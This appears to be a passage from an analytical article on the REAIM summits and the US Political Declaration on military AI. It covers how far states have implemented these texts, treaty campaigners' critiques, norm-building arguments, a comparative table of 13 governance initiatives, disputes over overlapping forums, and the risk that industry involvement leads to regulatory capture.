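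It is unclear whether the summits or the Declaration influenced British policy. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive on how its staff should develop and use AI responsibly, which requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for this purpose. The directive came after the Call to Action, the Declaration and the Blueprint and addresses similar topics, but its purpose was to put into practice ethical principles that the ministry had published in June 2022, before either process began. The summits may have helped officials finish the directive or defend it inside the ministry, but the dates alone cannot show that they did. The directive may even have influenced the summits on the appointment of responsible officers, because the summit texts took up that idea only in 2026.

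The Netherlands has probably done more than any other government to keep REAIM going, but that work is diplomatic. The closest thing to evidence about Dutch forces is the briefing in Maryland, where the government presented its national policies as a way of implementing the Declaration. This links the policies to the Declaration more directly than the dates do in the American or British case. CISSM's account does not describe the policies, so it does not show whether they were new or had been planned before the Declaration.

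Ukraine also gave a briefing, and the gap between policy and battle matters more there than in any other endorsing state. CISSM noted in 2024 that both Ukraine and Russia were using AI to sort the vast amount of information from the war, with humans still making the decisions. DefenseScoop reported that Ukraine and Israel had both joined the Declaration by October 2024. So at least two governments then at war had said they would test their systems, train the users and define what each system is for. Outsiders can rarely establish whether they did so for a given system in a given operation.

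### Why the effects are hard to trace

Part of the difficulty is that the texts provide for no common form of reporting. The Secretary-General's 2025 report is the closest substitute because it collects governments' submissions, but he had asked for views on opportunities and risks, not for an account of which commitments each government had carried out. Two states can both describe themselves as responsible while one tests every system and the other tests almost none, and a reader could not tell the difference from their statements.

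Secrecy makes this worse because militaries classify test results, rules of engagement and often the existence of a system. GC REAIM points out that this makes an adversary's technology harder to verify and verification more valuable. A government could be secretly ignoring the Declaration, or it could be carrying out legal reviews and audits that it will never publish. The lack of visible results from the working groups is therefore weak evidence that endorsing states did nothing, although it is good evidence that the process gave the public nothing to check.

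Even full disclosure would not show whether the texts caused governments to act. NATO adopted its own principles for responsible AI in 2021, and most of the governments that endorsed the Pathways belong to the alliance. They had reasons to write such policies without any summit, and commanders have practical reasons to want systems that work. Measuring the effect of the texts would require knowing what the same governments would have done without them. States that did not endorse are a poor comparison, because those that did were probably more willing to adopt such policies in the first place.

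The Pathways may eventually allow a better test, because some of their recommendations are specific enough to recognise in a national rulebook. If a defence ministry that had never required audit trails or a period of structured training introduced both in 2027 and cited the Pathways as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than another policy repeating the general principles. It is too early to conclude much from the absence of such a case, because less than a year has passed since A Coruña and defence ministries often take longer than that to revise a directive.

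## How analysts judge the summits and the declaration

Outsiders know little about what endorsing states changed in their armed forces, so how analysts judge the summits and the Declaration depends heavily on what they think such texts are for. Campaigners who want a treaty judge the texts by what they forbid, while researchers at security institutes more often ask whether governments are still working together. Some of these analysts have worked for the processes they judge or campaigned for an alternative.

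### Do voluntary texts get in the way of a treaty?

Human Rights Watch criticised both initiatives within three weeks of the first summit. In *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, delivered to the UN expert group, Wareham (2023) objected that the Call to Action and the Declaration both accept the development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law and ethical principles. She feared that they would encourage more investment in the weapons. She said voluntary measures suit countries that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something".

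Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, agrees, though its view is not really independent because Human Rights Watch co-founded it. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) complains that the Declaration neither prohibits nor regulates autonomous weapons, even though the United States had already joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in a written proposal at the UN talks accepting that some must be prohibited and others regulated. The Declaration also puts no limit on how long such a weapon may operate, over what area or against whom. The complaint is accurate, and a state could probably follow all ten measures while fielding a weapon that picks out human targets by itself.

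The usual reply is that most military AI is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves the strike. Stop Killer Robots' own examples support this reply. Before the Seoul summit, the campaign's *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) cited reports that Israel had used a system in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and that the United States had used similar tools to identify targets in Iraq and Syria.

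The campaign concluded that the law should cover these tools too. At A Coruña its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, asked for the military AI under discussion there to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). No forum is negotiating such a law, so for now the voluntary texts are among the few international documents written with these tools in mind. They offer little help in deciding whether the reported practice is acceptable, the question the campaign raised in 2024. Israel joined the Declaration that year without having to explain its system.

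The treaty route also has a poor record. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Human Rights Watch (2025) blames the lack of results on the consensus rule, which it says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have used to block negotiations. The talks made some progress in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the expert group's final report characterises autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, reliability or traceability.

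The US Declaration and the Pathways both address reliability and traceability through testing and records that a military can audit. Governments seem readier to accept such requirements in a voluntary text than in one that may become law. This is probably the best argument for voluntary texts, although the United States accepted the requirements under one administration and resisted the wording in Geneva under another.

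The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seventy of them supported negotiating a binding treaty, and seven countries proposed starting negotiations. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Its president, Julien Thoni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road".

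Twelve years of treaty talks have produced no treaty, while REAIM has produced three texts in three years. This comparison overstates REAIM's success, because governments agree more easily to texts that do not bind them. It also covers only talks under the convention. In 2023 Wareham was already urging states to leave the convention for a forum that decides by vote, where she said like-minded countries had concluded strong treaties in 15 months or less. A treaty may have enough votes there, since Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states as supporting the First Committee's October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons. It would probably start without the United States and Russia, as the 1997 ban on landmines did.

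There is little evidence that the voluntary texts drew effort away from a treaty. Austria sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and also led one of the Declaration's working groups. Panama endorsed the Pathways in 2026 and was among the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November. The United States opposed a treaty both before it wrote the Declaration and after it stopped promoting the Declaration. The texts may have taken up some of small foreign ministries' time, but the consensus rule is a much better explanation for the deadlock over a treaty.

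### The case for building norms first

The Declaration's defenders hoped that a group of willing states would agree on good practice, start to follow it and draw in others. They never presented it as a substitute for a ban. Depp made this case in March 2024, calling the text a "blueprint for a growing consensus" that would make military AI safer and more stable. He thought the first version's main failing was that the United States spoke alone. The revised version had signatories on several continents, including states that were not US treaty allies. As next steps, he proposed adding more signatories, above all the most important military allies, and finding agreement on the nuclear clause.

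The Declaration gained only four more endorsements between its March 2024 plenary and the end of that year, and the nuclear clause was never restored.

*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) applies political scientists' standard account of how international norms succeed to military AI. In this account, a few states first promote a norm. Once enough important states accept it, others follow quickly, which is called a cascade. Finally, states internalise the norm and follow it as a matter of course. The jump from 1 endorser to 46 in 2023 could have been the start of a cascade. But powerful states spread norms more easily because they have more chances to persuade others, and the Declaration depended on one powerful state, the United States. No other state took over when it lost interest.

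The summit texts support the norm-building case better. Their wording on legal reviews grew firmer from one summit to the next, as one would expect if a norm were taking hold. However, the Pathways dropped the Blueprint's wording on human control over the use of force, and fewer governments endorsed the Pathways than the Blueprint.

In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, a 2026 commentary for the European think tank ECDPM, Pearson doubts that such agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful countries openly sideline them. She argues that the United States and China both see dominance in AI as central to their power and will not give up an advantage out of caution. Her doubt is reasonable about those two countries. But Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine have all endorsed the Pathways, and rules that changed how their forces used AI would still be worth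 having. It is much less certain that these governments would keep to such rules against an enemy that ignored them.

### A comparison of 13 initiatives

Sweijs and Romansky also made the most systematic assessment. Tim Sweijs had a professional interest in the process as scientific adviser to the Global Commission's secretariat, but he and Romansky still find that states agree on little that could meaningfully guide their behaviour.

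The paper compares 13 international initiatives. Seven of them, including the Call to Action, the Declaration and NATO's AI strategy, concern military AI. The other six, such as the EU's AI Act, concern AI in general. Sweijs and Romansky sort the norms in these texts into seven subjects and assess them by three criteria. A norm is adoptable if important states are likely to agree to it, given their interests and values. It is verifiable if others can establish whether a state complies, and enforceable if there is some way to make states comply or to respond when they don't.

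| Subject | Adoptable | Verifiable | Enforceable | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with international law | High | Low | Low | Texts rarely specify which law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Fairly high | Difficult | Difficult | Duties of makers, users and states are unclear |
| Explainability and traceability | Medium | Feasible | Complicated | No required level for each type of system |
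| Bias and harm | Fairly high | Potentially high | Potentially, but less so | More about responding to harm than preventing it |
| Reliability | Fairly high | No clear rating | No clear rating | Standards not tied to particular uses |
| Governability (the ability to take control or switch off) | Fairly low | Higher | Low | Unclear who must step in |
| Exchange of practices | No clear rating | No clear rating | No clear rating | Ignores conflicts of interest, including between rivals |

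Compliance with international law is the clearest example of a commitment that almost any government can accept but that the texts give no practical way to test. Verification is also hard for technical reasons. A weapon with AI may look the same as one without it, some systems can switch between modes with and without AI, and an army can update the software after an inspector has left. Explainability and traceability are easier to verify because an auditor can examine a model's code and training, if the owner allows it.

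Sweijs and Romansky think states are fairly unlikely to adopt norms on governability. That rating is open to question, because 58 governments endorsed the Declaration, which includes a measure on switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. Perhaps states readily accept the idea when it is qualified by the word "appropriate" and no one inspects compliance.

Sweijs and Romansky measured how much attention a text gives a subject by its share of the words and the amount of detail, a method they admit is rough. The Declaration scores low on international law because only one of its ten points deals with it, but one short rule can require more of states than several paragraphs of acknowledgements. The ratings in the table also rest on their reading of the literature. Each rating covers a subject across all 13 initiatives, so the ratings do not show whether the Declaration is better than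 the Call to Action.

The paper came out the same month as the Seoul summit, so it does not cover the Blueprint or the Pathways. It mainly advised moving from general concepts to technical and operational detail, and covering the whole chain from production to battlefield use. The Pathways partly did this with audit trails, incident reporting and testing requirements in procurement. These measures would help a ministry check its own forces but would not let other states check the ministry.

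### Lost momentum and overlapping forums

Sweijs and Romansky thought in 2024 that having many initiatives could help because each might add to the others' momentum. Later assessments are less optimistic. In their February 2026 RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu treat endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI and call the low number in A Coruña a cause for concern. They think states lost momentum partly because the summit was delayed from the second half of 2025.

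The delay before the A Coruña summit is a weak explanation for its lower support. Nearly 19 months passed between the summits in The Hague and Seoul, and only about 17 between Seoul and A Coruña. If a long gap reduced support, the drop should have been larger at Seoul. The change in US policy and the more demanding text are more likely causes. Endorsement counts are also an imperfect measure of support, since far more states vote for UN resolutions on military AI than endorse summit documents.

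Vestner and Cleobury, writing for Just Security in July 2026, worry more about the number of forums. Military AI is discussed at the REAIM summits, in the General Assembly and in the talks on autonomous weapons, and they see a risk of confusion and scattered effort. Governments also attend UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and even large states find it difficult to take part properly in everything. Vestner and Cleobury would prefer one UN working group, open to all, as the main forum.

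Harjani and Liu reply that the UN resolutions complement the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea started both. This shared origin shows that the two were meant to fit together, but diplomats still have to attend both the summits and the UN talks. Harjani gave a better reason in July 2026, when he pointed out that the UN talks had not yet identified any specific points of agreement, while the summits had produced agreed texts. He also thinks a smaller forum suits technical subjects that the General Assembly would handle badly, such as how to test military AI or how it affects commanders' decisions. Vestner and Cleobury also see some value in the summits, mainly because they bring in companies.

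Russia is not entirely alone in charging that REAIM serves a narrow group. Stop Killer Robots, which is not an ally of Russia, made a related point about the first summit, in The Hague. It objected that the Dutch and US governments both presented their texts at the closing ceremony, which left participants no chance to engage with either. The criticism applies less to the later summits, which followed regional consultations open to governments outside Europe. Russia's own demand for consensus weakens its case further, because a single country could then impose its will on the others by blocking any result.

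Vestner and Cleobury nonetheless suggest that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to join a UN process, since each could block anything it disliked. The November conference on autonomous weapons shows the likely drawback, because the majority could have opened negotiations there if consensus had not been required.

As for the summits themselves, Harjani and Liu want the next one to move away from outcome documents and work on implementation. Harjani later made three proposals for Nairobi:

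- Working groups could write guidelines on specific issues, an idea he takes from the US Declaration.
- A permanent platform could bring in private companies, which are often missing from talks between governments.
- Broader regional consultations could help more states to build expertise.

The third proposal looks the easiest to defend, because a ministry without specialists can't carry out a legal review of an AI system, even if it endorses the idea. Vestner and Cleobury similarly propose that the summits give countries of the global south better access to the people who develop the technology. Working groups are riskier, because the Declaration's three left no known public results, and a summit that replaced its public document with closed groups might leave outsiders with even less to judge. Nairobi could avoid this by requiring each group to publish its guidelines by a set date.

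### Companies in the room

Analysts disagree most about the proposal for a permanent platform for companies. The practical case for it is that companies make the design choices that shape these systems long before any army deploys them, as Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for the UN research institute UNIDIR. A summit without engineers might ask for something nobody can build, or miss the stage at which a fault is still cheap to fix. UNIDIR has an interest in the proposal because it has already published a voluntary code for companies, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

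Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept most of this case but warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules meant to govern them. Their SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), notes that states insist on keeping all governance decisions for themselves, but argues that formal control is not enough. A government that depends on a supplier to explain what is technically possible may make every decision itself and still decide as the supplier would like. Blanchard and Bruun want states to know enough to set the terms on which companies take part. They do not oppose contact with industry, and SIPRI (2026) reports that their institute hosted a closed dialogue between states and companies that September.

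Other critics doubt the companies' good faith. Stop Killer Robots complained that the Seoul summit was also an industry event, where military AI was on exhibition and firms that profit from selling it to armies took part. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a 2026 report with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, finds that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. If so, a voluntary code for industry is a weak safeguard. But companies are sometimes more cautious than governments, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

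None of this establishes that companies have captured REAIM. The Blueprint's statement that responsible AI should not hamper innovation would suit suppliers, but many governments also want this and could have written it without companies' help. Hosts could make corporate influence easier to judge by publishing companies' comments on draft texts.

Governments also have power over the companies they buy from. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* argues that states can carry out political commitments through procurement if they design the process for that purpose. A ministry could refuse to pay for a system that arrives without test results or an audit trail. This needs no new agreement between states, and it would produce contracts and test records that a parliament or national auditor might be able to inspect. But someone in the ministry must know what to ask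 for, the same expertise Blanchard and Bruun want governments to have.

### Where the verdicts differ

Analysts largely agree on some points. Depp, who supports the Declaration, wrote that it was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework. Sweijs and Romansky, Harjani, and campaigners all want states to be more specific, though the campaigners want the detail in law and the others would accept it in guidelines or technical standards.

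Several of the disputes are about facts, so better evidence could settle them. One is whether the texts would encourage investment in autonomous weapons, as Wareham feared, although governments had plenty of other reasons to invest and she offered no way to separate the causes. Another is whether a UN process would take attention away from REAIM. That should become clearer soon, because the Geneva dialogues on military AI are due in 2027 and 2028 and the Nairobi summit falls in the same period.

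The analysts' remaining disagreements come from different definitions of success, so more evidence would not settle them. Stop Killer Robots wants legal prohibitions that protect civilians, so a voluntary text would fall short even if every state endorsed it. Depp looked for a growing group of states that accept the same principles. Sweijs and Romansky add that others must be able to check compliance. The Pathways have 18 fewer endorsements than the Blueprint but are more specific, which makes compliance easier to check. They are therefore a step back by Depp's standard and partly a step forward by Sweijs and Romansky's.
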